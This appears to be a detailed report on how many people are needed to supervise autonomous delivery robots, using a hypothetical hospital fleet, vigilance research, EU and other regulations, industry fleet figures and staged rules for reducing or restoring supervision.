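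People are also bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge, quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happened. Bainbridge concludes that people can't do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it.

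Taking over suddenly is also difficult, because the operator must act on very little information. Someone who has been controlling the process by hand already has a sense of where it is heading. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing.

Later experiments partly support this. Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues (2021) summarise two of the best-known studies in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*. Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that people understood less of what was going on in a task as automation did more of it. Onnasch and colleagues found in a 2014 meta-analysis that more automation generally improved performance in routine work, but that performance declined in demanding situations that called for critical decisions. The evidence on awareness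 was less consistent, and some experiments found little or no effect.

A robot can also need far fewer commands without needing less attention. *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, by Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies, describes a test in which one experienced user drove a small tracked robot over two courses, four times each. The user steered throughout in half the runs, and in the other half picked points for the robot to drive to while the robot avoided some obstacles and climbed stairs by itself.

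| Course | Time spent giving commands when steering | Time spent giving commands with more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: about 270 metres of paved road | 92–99% | 26–30% |
| Hard: about 160 metres with grass, a kerb and stairs | 79–81% | 45–51% |

The user spent about 70 per cent less time on commands on the easy course and 40 per cent less on the hard one, but watched the screen throughout every run because the robot could not detect drop-offs such as kerbs and stairs and could drive into the path of a moving car. The percentages are only a rough guide, since they come from one user and eight runs, but the reason for watching applies to any robot with the same weaknesses. At the hospital's crossing, the supervisor takes two seconds to press "go" and then watches for the remaining 88. A supplier who counts only the two seconds will calculate a fan-out 45 times too high for the crossing.

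In the experiment by Olatunji and colleagues, 20 people played a caregiver visiting an older person's home through a robot with a camera and screen. Each person did an easy task and a hard task in two ways. In one, they steered and the robot slowed down near obstacles. In the other, they chose a destination and the robot drove there, though they could take over at any time. The easy task was to find the resident (played by another robot), exchange greetings and return. The hard task included checking a door, a tap and a charger, and looking for objects on the floor that someone might trip over.

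Olatunji and colleagues conclude that more automation improved performance on the easy task and less automation improved it on the hard one. They base this on people's ratings of their own performance on a five-point scale. On the easy task, people rated themselves 4.3 with autonomous driving and 3.7 when steering. On the hard task, they rated themselves 4.2 with autonomous driving and 4.5 when steering. Completion counts did not follow this pattern. On the easy task, 17 people finished with autonomous driving and 19 when steering. On the hard task, 11 finished with autonomous driving and 10 when steering.

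The results for the objects on the floor are more useful to the hospital. Only 8 of the 20 people noticed the object in the robot's path when they were steering, and 9 when the robot drove itself. Some may have missed it because they assumed they had already seen most of the floor. Twelve of the 20 also took over from the autonomous driving at some point, for example because the robot was stuck or they didn't know what it was doing. A display that shows why the robot has stopped could prevent some of those takeovers.

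Experience affects whether intervening helps. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the simulated robot explored no more of the tunnels after novices' early interventions than it did when nobody intervened. People with intermediate or long experience improved the result overall, but in one of the four tunnels the robot did better alone than with human help.

Novices were also about as confident as experienced participants, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8. The intermediate group rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question, so the exact figures mean little, but a new supervisor's confidence is not good evidence that they are ready. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to judge for themselves when it needed help.

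### Staffing the hospital's shift

The six robots make 120 trips in a ten-hour day. Each trip needs 2 minutes of planned help, for a total of 4 hours, 3 of them at the crossing. Fifteen interventions of 3 minutes add 45 minutes. One supervisor doing all of this would be busy for 4.75 hours, or 47.5 per cent of the day. Eight robots would bring that to 63 per cent and nine to 71 per cent, so one supervisor should have at most eight.

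Even with six robots, one that needs help will often have to wait, because the other five keep the supervisor busy for about 40 per cent of the time. The supervisor spends most of that time on the crossing, and can't leave it halfway through to deal with a blocked lift.

Alerts should therefore show where each robot is, why it stopped and how long it can safely wait. The supervisor's screen can then list a robot that can wait two minutes in a lift doorway above one that can wait ten in a wide corridor. Olsen and Goodrich warn that automatic ranking can go wrong. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list although the supervisor can do nothing for it. The supervisor needs a way to hand that robot over to a technician and remove it from the list. The hospital should also stage a fault every week to test the alerts, since a day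 without alerts could mean either that no robot needed help or that the alarm is broken.

The half-hour limit on vigilance applies to uneventful watching. At 12 crossings an hour, the supervisor watches for only 90 seconds about every five minutes, so fatigue over the whole day is a greater concern than boredom. At night, when robots might cross once an hour, nobody should have to watch the road between crossings, because the robot can wait at the kerb and call. If a new route temporarily needs continuous watching, two people should take turns of no more than 30 minutes.

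None of the experiments shows how long a shift can safely be. The aircraft sessions lasted 30 minutes each. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which tested how remote operators guide automated vehicles past road works, found that people could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied handling two than one. But those operators were rested and alert. The hospital can compare how quickly its supervisors answer calls in the first and last hours of a shift, and shorten the shift if they are much slower at the end.

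Supervisors need regular practice because they rarely have to steer the robots. People steered for only 600 metres in the two-day trial, and the hardest rescue, a robot stopped in the middle of the road, may happen once a year. Each supervisor could spend half an hour a month on staged problems, such as backing a robot out of a lift or getting one off a closed road. They should have to pass the same exercises before their first shift. A 15-minute overlap between shifts would let the next supervisor learn which robots have had problems before taking over.

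If the connection fails while a robot is on the road, the robot follows the instructions it already has for that case. The supervisor should stop the next robot from following it onto the road and send someone to the kerb. A frozen picture is more dangerous than a blank one because it can look like an empty road, so the screen should show the picture's age and block the "go" button when the picture is more than a second old. The hospital should keep a list of the robots' last known positions on a separate network so porters can find them all if the main network fails.

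A second supervisor shortens the waits considerably. In the example with 20 robots, if two supervisors each watched ten, one call in eight would wait. If they shared all 20, so that whoever was free took the next call, only about one in 36 would wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) proposes the same arrangement for automated cars joining a motorway, with one central group of supervisors instead of a separate queue for each slip road.

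People supervising the same robots don't need to do the same job. *HELP* (2026) describes two people looking after twelve robots that are learning new tasks. One stays at the controls and takes over robots remotely. The other walks among the robots, resets them, and decides which ones need a takeover. This division avoids time lost walking back and forth and switching between tasks. The paper describes one team's practice and does not compare it with other ways of dividing the work.

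The hospital could divide the work in a similar way, with a supervisor at the screen and a porter on call who can reach any lift within two minutes. The porter can do other work, as long as they can drop it. A ward nurse would be a poor choice because research has linked interruptions of nurses to errors in giving medication, as Siwek and Świetlicka note. The hospital also needs a second trained supervisor to cover breaks. If nobody is available, the robots can keep working indoors but must stay off the road.

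## What law and safety standards require

The supervision required by the laws and standards below depends on where the robot works, what it does and, in some cases, whether it has an autonomous mode at all. None of them bases supervision on a TRL, and none uses a published scale of autonomy such as Beer's or J3016. The hospital's staffing plan has to satisfy them whatever grades its assessors have given the robot.

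Most of these rules bind the robot's manufacturer, but they also shape the supervisor's job, because the manufacturer has to build the screen, the alerts and the stop command to comply with them. The hospital has its own duties under national workplace safety law.

### When the EU's machinery rules start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive governs new machines. It has rules for drivers but none for people who supervise self-driving machines.

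The regulation applies to machines when they enter the market or first go into service. The hospital's six robots are already working, so nobody has to rebuild them. A seventh robot of the same model that reaches the market in February 2027 must meet the new rules. The fleet could then contain robots that look identical but give the supervisor different information and controls.

An old robot can come under the new rules if someone makes a "substantial modification" to it. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures. If a hospital bolted a tall medicine cabinet onto a robot, and the robot then needed a wider base to keep it from tipping over, the hospital would probably take on the legal duties of a manufacturer for that change.

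The regulation exempts machines designed specially for military or police use, so it would not cover a TALON built for an army. It also exempts research machines for temporary use in laboratories, but that exemption would not cover the four-legged parcel robot once it is out on a pavement. Makers can show a machine that doesn't comply at a trade fair if they put up a sign saying so and protect the people watching. These last two exemptions come closest to a rule about readiness, but neither depends on a TRL.

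Guidance on the Machinery Regulation is late. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, records that the Commission was still preparing its first decision on harmonised standards under the regulation. Makers who follow these standards gain a legal presumption that their machine complies. The Commission is also writing a non-binding guide. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page from a seller of safety software, four chapters were out by 11 November 2026, but the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. For now, suppliers have to work out the supervision rules from the legal text.

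### What a self-driving machine must do, and what its supervisor can do

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which the machine must perform all its essential safety functions in the area where it travels and works without an operator's permanent involvement. The regulation distinguishes only between machines that have this mode and those that don't, with no further levels of autonomy.

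An autonomous machine must work inside an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby. If the risk assessment shows that both are needed, the maker must provide both. A hospital can't fence off its corridors, so its robots need detection devices. The control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders.

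Makers must first remove hazards or reduce them through design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the remaining risks. They cannot use a warning, such as an instruction to watch the robot closely, to make up for poor design.

Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function, which links it to a person at a distance:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What must the supervisor be able to see? | A complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning |
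| When must it send an alert? | When an unforeseen or dangerous situation has arisen, or is about to, and the supervisor needs to intervene |
| What can the supervisor order? | Stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state |
| When can the supervisor give these orders? | Only when they can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working |
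| What happens if the function is not active? | The machine must be unable to operate |

The European Union describes this surveillance as "non permanent". The function has to be on whenever the robot is working, but nobody has to watch the screen constantly. The regulation sets no limit on the number of robots per supervisor.

It does direct makers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This rule protects operators, a term that covers anyone who operates or moves the machine, which probably includes the supervisor. A design that relied on someone watching an empty road for hours would be hard to reconcile with this rule, and the vigilance experiments suggest that it would not work well.

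A lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and neither must a foreseeable human error, such as a supervisor approving a crossing without looking.

The regulation also requires records, but they will not replace the hospital's log because they would not show, for example, that a porter freed a wheel at a lift door. Machines must collect evidence of any "intervention" in their safety software, which here means changing or tampering with it. The maker must ensure that these changes, and the versions of the safety software, can be traced for five years after each upload. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, the regulation also requires a record of its safety-related decisions, kept for one year.

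Self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that checks products against EU rules. An ordinary laser scanner that detects people does not need one if its maker fully applies suitable harmonised standards. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a camera-based detector that the supplier trains once and then leaves unchanged, since its behaviour no longer evolves. IBF Solutions reports that the guide's editors had not fully agreed on their text about AI-supported safety functions, so a supplier with such a detector should ask a notified body early.

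### The AI Act reaches most robots indirectly

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it, bring it to a safe stop, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning autonomy. It requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". But it names no autonomy scale, so a supplier can't meet the requirement by quoting a level. It would be more useful to describe what the robot and the person each do in a specific situation, such as at a crossing.

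Article 14 of the AI Act does not directly bind makers of delivery robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products to which the Act's detailed requirements apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The new requirements will cover AI that counts as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine, or the machine itself, and the machine requires an outside assessment. A car detector is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions. Software that just finds the quickest route counts as one only if its failure would endanger somebody.

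A robot can still come under Article 14 in other ways. If it identified people by their faces, that function could fall under the rules for high-risk uses, which apply from 2 December 2027. If the robot counted as a medical device, its AI could fall under the rules for high-risk products, which apply from 2 August 2028. Neither case applies to a robot that only carries linen.

### Pavement rules in South Korea and the United States

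Since November 2023, South Korea has allowed outdoor mobile robots that pass a safety certification to use pavements, where traffic law treats them as pedestrians. At launch, the scheme covered robots of up to 500 kg and 15 km/h, with 16 tests that included keeping to the permitted area and using pedestrian crossings. Requirements also differ above and below 100 kg, so a buyer needs to know a robot's mass before looking them up.

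Such a certification scheme resembles a readiness assessment in that the robot has to pass tests before it goes into service. But the certificate is not a TRL, and passing does not show how the robot will perform on a particular hospital's road.

American rules differ between states and cities, and two early ones show how far apart they can be:

| | Washington State, 2019 law | San Francisco, 2017 rules for test permits |
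|---|---|---|
| Who must watch? | Someone who controls or monitors the robot | A human operator |
| From where? | May be remote | Within 30 feet (9 metres) |
| Top speed on pavements | 6 mph (9.7 km/h) | 3 mph (4.8 km/h) |

At 0.9 metres per second (3.2 km/h), the hospital's robots would be slow enough for the rules in both San Francisco and Washington, but their staffing would differ. In San Francisco, six robots spread over a campus would have needed about six people outdoors, even if the robots had gone a month without an intervention. In Washington, one remote supervisor could monitor several robots, provided that person could keep up. Legislators can amend such rules quickly, so a company should check the current text before it plans a route.

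### What the standards ask for

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they describe in more detail than the laws do how a robot should protect people.

ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including many of the robots that carry goods in warehouses. A truck must detect people in its path and stop. The system that does this must reach performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades for safety functions, which means it must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The hospital's fleet, at 60 robot hours a day, would take about 46 years to run a million hours.

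This grade covers faults in the safety system. It doesn't mean the sensor will detect everything, so a scanner with no faults may still miss a glass door.

ISO 3691-4 also requires the site's managers to divide the routes into zones. Where a person would not have enough room to get out of the way, the trucks must slow down or the managers must restrict access. The standard doesn't cover the additional hazards of public zones or public roads, so a supplier's certificate is useful evidence for a hospital's service corridors but not enough for a lobby at visiting time.

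For farm machines, ISO 18497 has had four parts since 2024, covering design, protection against obstacles, zones for autonomous work, and testing. It distinguishes partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. These broad classes don't match levels 0 to 5 on the field-robot scale.

UL 3300 covers service robots, including those used for communication, education and entertainment, and addresses hazards such as fire, electric shock and injury from the robot's movement. It suits a robot that works among the public better than a standard for industrial trucks, but showing that the robot's battery is safe and its body is stable does not establish that one supervisor can look after six robots.

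Cutting power to the motors usually makes a machine safe, but a robot that must actively balance, such as one with two legs, would then fall over, possibly onto someone nearby. To stop safely, it might need to sit down before cutting the power. ISO 25785-1, which is still in development, is meant to set safety requirements for industrial robots of this kind, whether they have legs or wheels. Because the project concerns industrial workplaces, it would not settle what the parcel robot should do on a pavement.

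The table shows whether each rule depends on either of the grades:

| Rule | Level of autonomy | Readiness level | What mainly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Only whether the machine has an autonomous mode | No | The machine's hazards and surroundings |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One factor, with no scale | No | Risk and context of use |
| South Korean certification | No | No | Tests, mass and speed |
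| Washington State | No | No | Use on pavements |
| San Francisco | No | No, though the permits were for testing | Use on pavements |
| ISO 3691-4 | No | No | Zones and who may enter them |
| ISO 18497 | Three broad classes | No | Type of machine and zone |
| UL 3300 | No | No | Type of robot and its hazards |
| ISO 25785-1, in development | No | No | Whether the robot must balance |

### The hospital's robots under the EU rules

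Suppose the hospital orders new robots for its second campus, and they reach the market in March 2027. They should meet the Machinery Regulation in the corridors if they reliably detect people and their supervisory function works. But a forward-facing camera may not be enough for a remote restart, because the supervisor must be able to see the area where the robot will move. Fixed cameras at lift lobbies and blind corners would help.

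The hospital planned to let its robots work indoors when no trained supervisor is available. With the new robots, the supervisory function would have to remain active, and someone would have to receive the alerts. The hospital should send them to a named person's phone and train that person to respond. If the network fails, the robots can't carry on delivering, and they mustn't create a hazard by stopping. The supplier should therefore demonstrate what a robot does when it loses its connection halfway through a lift door.

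When a lift is crowded, the supervisor currently sends the robot to another one. That order is neither a stop nor a start, and it's hard to describe as moving the robot to a safe position. The supplier could program the robot to choose another lift by itself, or let the supervisor enter a new destination through the system that porters use. The unfinished guide would need to clarify whether the second option respects the limit on a supervisor's orders.

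Remotely steering a robot around a parked ambulance brings additional requirements, because the regulation treats the person steering as a "driver". The robot needs a remote-control mode that meets the rules for such modes, and it must stop automatically if the driver loses control or the control signal doesn't arrive in time.

The robots must be able to slow down, stop and stay put on every gradient their maker allows. If the hospital's steep ramp exceeds that limit, the hospital should keep them off it, even under close supervision.

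The road is the hardest case. A robot crossing it autonomously would have to provide its own safety functions, but this robot often misses fast cars. A supervisor can't make up for this, because the regulation requires the robot to protect people by itself even under supervision. The crossing therefore looks more like remote control, with the supervisor as the driver. But a remote-controlled machine must stop "automatically and immediately" when it loses the signal, which could leave the robot in front of a car. The mobile signal near this road is poor, so that could happen often. The old directive has the same stop rule, so the first campus should review its crossing now.

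The best solution is to keep cars away from the robot. A barrier or traffic light could hold traffic until the robot signals that it has crossed, and keep holding it if the connection fails. That would remove most of the hazard, which is what the regulation requires makers to try first. The hospital must also check national traffic law, because the Machinery Regulation does not give a robot permission to use a road. Porters should take the supplies across until the traffic control and the legal question are both settled.

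## Changing supervision as the robot improves or gets worse

Suppose the second campus starts with two of the new robots, which work only in its ground-floor corridors. Together they run for 20 robot hours a day, or 100 in a five-day week. At first a porter walks beside each one. That saves no labour, so the hospital will want to reduce supervision as soon as it safely can.

### From a person beside the robot to help on request

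The hospital plans four stages:

1. Beside the robot: a porter walks with it and carries a stop button.
2. On site: someone does other work in the building, checks on the robot now and then, and can reach it within two minutes.
3. Remote watching: a supervisor watches live video from another building, with a porter on call.
4. Help on request: the supervisor does other work and responds to the robot's alerts.

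Each reduction in supervision removes some help that a person was providing. Once the porter leaves the robot's side, nobody can stop it within a second. When the robot is watched remotely, nobody nearby is responsible for checking on it. When people help only on request, nobody notices a failure that the robot doesn't report. The evidence for each reduction has to show that the robot can do without that help.

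| Step | Evidence needed | Trial period | Who approves | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the robot → on site | No safety interventions; the robot passes the one-hour test at visiting time | 3 weeks, 300 robot hours | The hospital's safety officer | One safety intervention, or any contact with a person |
| On site → remote watching | At most 4 rescues by hand; the robot waits somewhere harmless when its connection fails | 4 weeks, 400 robot hours | The safety officer and the head porter | 4 rescues by hand in one week, or an unreliable video link |
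| Remote watching → help on request | No silent failures, either in 60 staged faults or in ordinary service | 6 weeks, 600 robot hours | An independent panel of three | One silent failure |

These numbers are what a cautious hospital might choose for slow indoor robots, since no standard sets them. The whole sequence takes at least 13 weeks. Before it begins, the robots must already detect people and stop for them in a closed corridor, because under the EU's machinery rules a porter watching the robot can't replace the robot's own protection.

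Three hundred hours without a safety intervention support a mean of at least 100 hours between interventions. With two robots, that could still mean one a week, so somebody stays on site and the porter goes back after a single safety intervention. The limit of four rescues in 400 hours supports a mean of about 44 hours between rescues, or roughly one every two working days, which a porter on call can handle.

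For the last step, the hospital stages two faults a day for 30 working days. One supervisor works from the alerts alone, while a second watches the video and steps in if the first gets no alert. Even if the robots report all 60 faults, they could be missing up to 5 per cent of such failures. Help on request is therefore suitable only where an unreported failure is unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a corridor with slow robots. It is not suitable for the road crossing on the first campus, however good the record there.

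The supplier presents its evidence but has no vote on reducing supervision, because it can sell more robots if each one needs fewer staff. Any supervisor, porter or nurse can immediately send a robot back a stage. Only the people who approved its move to the later stage can return it there, once they know what went wrong. If the hospital is short of staff for the current stage, it parks the robot, because a staff shortage doesn't show that the robot needs less supervision.

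### Baemin's robots in Seoul

Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, went from watching its delivery robots constantly to helping them on request in under two years, but the preparation took much longer. Its operating company, Woowa Brothers, began the robot project in 2017 and held trials on university campuses and in apartment complexes, offices and airports, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026). It first used robots from a Chinese manufacturer. Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics laboratory, says in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026) that improvements based on field experience took too long to reach those robots, so the company developed its own. It presented the new robot, Dilly, in November 2023.

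The commercial service started in February 2025 around one Baemin store in the Gangnam district of Seoul. The company's figures for December 2026 come from Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, and 변 adds the one for April:

| | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | More than 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | About 2.5 km |
| Distance driven alone each month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
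| Remote interventions per delivery | Starting level | About one-eighth of that |
| Robots per remote operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 (more than 10 in April 2026) |

The robots drive 99.2 per cent of their distance alone. If that share is 7,000 km a month, people account for about another 56 km, which happens to be how far the whole fleet drove alone in a month at the start.

At a walking pace of 4 km/h, 56 km of steering takes 14 hours a month, or about half an hour of each 14-hour service day. Lee gives no average length for an intervention, so the half hour could consist of fewer than five interventions of 400 metres each or about 187 of 10 metres each.

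### Why one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots

The two newspapers explain the change differently. 변 connects it with the rising share of driving that the robots do alone. Lee reports that the company credits a new monitoring system, which gives operators a specific task when a robot needs help. Operators previously had to watch every robot continuously.

The reorganisation seems to have mattered a great deal, judging by the company's own numbers. The distance the robots drove alone grew 125-fold while the average trip became 17 per cent longer, so deliveries grew roughly 107-fold. Each delivery needs one-eighth as many interventions, so the total number of interventions is about 13 times what it was. The fleet is only about five times as large, so each robot now needs more interventions a month than at the start, because it makes many more deliveries.

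This is a rough estimate, partly because nobody has published how much of the early driving people did. If they did half of it, total interventions rose about sevenfold, and interventions per robot still rose slightly. Fewer interventions per robot therefore can't explain why one operator can oversee so many. In February 2025 the four robots covered 56 km, or about half a kilometre a day each, so the operators were mostly watching robots that hardly moved.

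Better autonomy probably made the reorganisation possible, because operators can look away only if the robots stop safely and report their problems. The interventions may also have become shorter. There is no sign that robots now wait much longer for help. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17 per cent, even though the trips were longer. An average can hide a few long waits, though, and Lee's account has no figures for collisions or unreported failures, which a hospital would need before it copied the ratio.

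### Serve's one-third reduction

Serve Robotics works on a much larger scale, reporting 2,000 deployed robots in 20 US cities at the end of 2025 (Serve Robotics, 2026). Rojas reports that in December 2026 the company announced that a new navigation system had cut supervisors' interventions by a third in its early rollout and raised speeds by more than 50 per cent in difficult, crowded surroundings. The system replaces hand-written navigation rules with one learned model that uses laser and camera data.

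A third is a much smaller reduction than Baemin's seven-eighths, but the two figures are hard to compare. Baemin's covers 22 months from the start of a small service, when large improvements are easiest. Serve's covers one software change in a fleet that already had years of experience. Rojas also doesn't specify whether the reduction is per delivery, per kilometre or per hour. Suppose it is per kilometre. Where the robots drive 50 per cent faster, they cover one and a half times the distance in an hour with two-thirds as many interventions per kilometre:

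1.5 × 2/3 = 1

In those places, the supervisor would get as many calls per robot hour as before. The company would complete more deliveries with the same staff, but one supervisor could not take on more robots.

The starting rate of interventions is missing too. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that the public record contains no remote-assistance rate for Serve's deliveries. Cutting interventions by a third would free a supervisor for other robots if the starting rate were 30 a day, but would make almost no difference to staffing if it were three a month.

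### More robots, more work

A fleet can need more human work in total even as each robot needs less. The first campus shows how. Its six robots make 20 trips a day each and take up 4.75 hours of a supervisor's time. Suppose the hospital expands to 24 robots that need an intervention only a quarter as often, and that better software halves the planned help on each trip:

| | 6 robots now | 24 better robots |
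|---|---|---|
| Interventions per robot per day | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Planned help per trip | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Supervisor time per robot per day | 47.5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Supervisor time for the fleet per day | 4.75 hours | 8.75 hours |

Each robot takes up 54 per cent less of the supervisor's time, but the fleet is four times as large, so the total rises by 84 per cent. One person would be busy for 87.5 per cent of a ten-hour day, well above the 70 per cent at which performance suffers. The hospital would need a second supervisor even though every robot had improved.

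The total grows whenever the fleet grows by a larger factor than the help per robot shrinks. Most of the remaining work in this example is planned help, which isn't included in a count of interventions. Other jobs, such as cleaning cameras and changing tyres, grow with the number of robots or the distance they drive, however well they navigate. Some jobs can be automated. Woowa Brothers, for example, developed a system that uses data from the robots' daily deliveries to update their maps, including with changes caused by construction work.

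### What should bring closer supervision back

Approval for a stage depends on the conditions of the trial. When those conditions change, the hospital should restore closer supervision before anything goes wrong.

At a new site, or on a new part of a route, a person goes back to staying beside the robot, but only there. If the second campus opens its first floor to the robots, the porter walks with them in the lifts and upstairs, while the ground-floor corridors stay at their current stage. *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) reports that Baemin plans to deliver to apartment doors in Seoul in 2027. This will take robots with a record on pavements into lifts and hallways, where one operator for more than 20 robots may be far too few at first.

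After an update to the driving software, a robot goes back one stage. The supplier should install the update on one robot first and keep the old version ready. On the first campus, one robot runs for 100 hours in ten working days and would normally need about 25 interventions. If it needs 50, the update has almost certainly made it worse, but 30 could easily be chance, so the hospital should also repeat the staged faults and compare the causes of the interventions. The same caution applies to new hardware. According to 전, the model of Dilly that entered service in 2026 has a new body, processor, rear camera and sensors, so the older model's record is only partial evidence of how the new one will perform.

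Staff need a rule for bad weather that they can apply in the morning without a meeting. A trial in May doesn't show how the robots handle snow, so on the first day of snow they should stay indoors or have someone beside them outdoors. They can return to their normal stage when the paths are clear. The rule should cover any weather that the trial didn't include, since even sunshine can make things worse, as it did for the driverless forklift whose sensors reacted to dust and glare. In August 2026, Kim told 전 that Baemin was still improving its software for bad weather. The company wants robots to deliver when the weather is too bad for human riders, but the robots probably have the least experience in those conditions.

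A rising intervention rate is harder to recognise, because the number varies from day to day anyway. The six robots on the first campus average 15 interventions a day. If these occur at random, 25 or more will happen on only about one working day in 90, so 25 is a reasonable daily alarm. But if the average crept up to 20, this alarm would go off on only about one day in six. A weekly limit of 95, when the hospital expects 75, would catch the same rise in about seven weeks out of ten.

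When an alarm goes off, the hospital should first find out where the extra interventions occurred. If one robot with a dirty camera caused most of them, someone should clean the camera, and the other five robots can continue as before. The hospital should also look into a sudden fall in the intervention rate, because staff may have stopped recording their help.

### ARC: permission that lapses by itself

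People are slow to restore supervision once they have saved money by reducing it. Eide and Holt (September 2026), in *ARC*, describe a proposal from the company Wybe Labs that would reduce a robot's autonomy automatically. The scheme has three layers: safety tests of the robot's AI model, independent certification of the whole robot, and permission to work.

The permission layer, Levels of Earned Autonomy, covers one robot, one type of task and one site. Its autonomy levels run from A0 (a person steers) through A1 (assisted execution), A2 (supervised task autonomy), A3 (conditional autonomy) and A4 (limited high autonomy) to A5 (open autonomy). A robot can't reach A5, because Eide and Holt see no evidence that could justify it yet.

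The type of contact a robot has with people limits its level. A robot that physically helps someone, for example by supporting a patient who is standing up, can't go above A2 and needs live supervision, however good its record. For clinical actions on the body, the limit is A1, and healthcare staff remain responsible for those actions. A supply robot that only works near people and interacts with them has no such limit. If the hospital fitted its robots with handles for patients to lean on, the A2 limit would apply because the robots would be physically assisting people.

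How a robot learns also limits the level it can reach. A robot whose software is frozen, or changes only through controlled updates, can reach A4. One that learns on site can reach A3, and one that learns from the rest of its fleet is limited to A2 unless each site controls which changes it accepts.

Permission is provisional at first. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts at A2. To earn A3, it must meet these conditions:

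- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site;
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours that are due to the robot's behaviour;
- the correct fallback in at least 98 per cent of exceptions, which means securing anything it holds, announcing its status, withdrawing to a safe place, notifying the responsible person and waiting;
- no unresolved incident involving a near miss, an injury or worse.

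If a robot stops meeting the conditions for keeping its permission, the permission is automatically suspended and the robot drops one level. A minor injury or a near miss also suspends the permission automatically. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes the permission.

The intervention limit of one in 400 hours is very strict. The robots on the hospital's first campus need about 100 interventions in that time, although some are not due to the robots' behaviour. A 400-hour trial is also too short to prove that a robot meets the limit. One intervention in 400 hours supports a mean of only about 84 hours between interventions, and supporting a mean of 400 hours with one intervention would take almost 1,900 hours. The fallback condition has a similar problem. A robot needs at least 50 exceptions before it can make one mistake and still score 98 per cent.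 A robot that rarely gets into trouble would take years to reach 50, but staging faults would solve this.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed thresholds haven't been empirically validated, and no regulator or standards body has adopted the scheme. Its environment classes cover controlled industrial sites, certified institutions and private households, so the hospital's road doesn't fit any of them.

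The automatic drop is still worth copying because it removes the temptation to delay in the hope of another good week. But a lower level protects people only if somebody is there to provide the extra supervision. If a faulty update meant that all six robots needed a person beside them again, the hospital would have to find six people. Its rule should be that a robot drops a stage if staff are available and parks if they are not.

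### Switching levels during a task

When a supervisor takes over to steer the robot around a parked ambulance, the robot's level of autonomy changes for only a minute, and the approved stage of supervision stays the same. The robot's software could also make this switch, so the hospital needs to decide whether the supervisor, the software or both may do so.

*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) tests software that switches a robot between remote steering and autonomous driving. The software continuously compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would choose. If the robot falls too far behind for long enough, the software takes control from whichever is driving, the person or the robot, and gives it to the other. It does not switch while the robot is reversing, because someone is probably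 trying to get it out of a tight spot.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a small maze and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner. In another, the person had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot was moving. The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, where 12 people searched for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims and marked them on a floor plan. A box narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces disturbed the scanner.

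| Who could switch | Simulated robot, average time | Real robot, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the person steered throughout | No time given (tested in an earlier study) | 366 seconds |
| Only the person | 419 seconds | 328 seconds |
| Only the software | 392 seconds | Not tested |
| The person or the software | 374 seconds | 350 seconds |

In simulation, people were fastest when both they and the software could switch. They also found the work easier than when they had to make every switch themselves. But the times for the condition where only the person could switch came from runs the same 16 people had done seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the difference.

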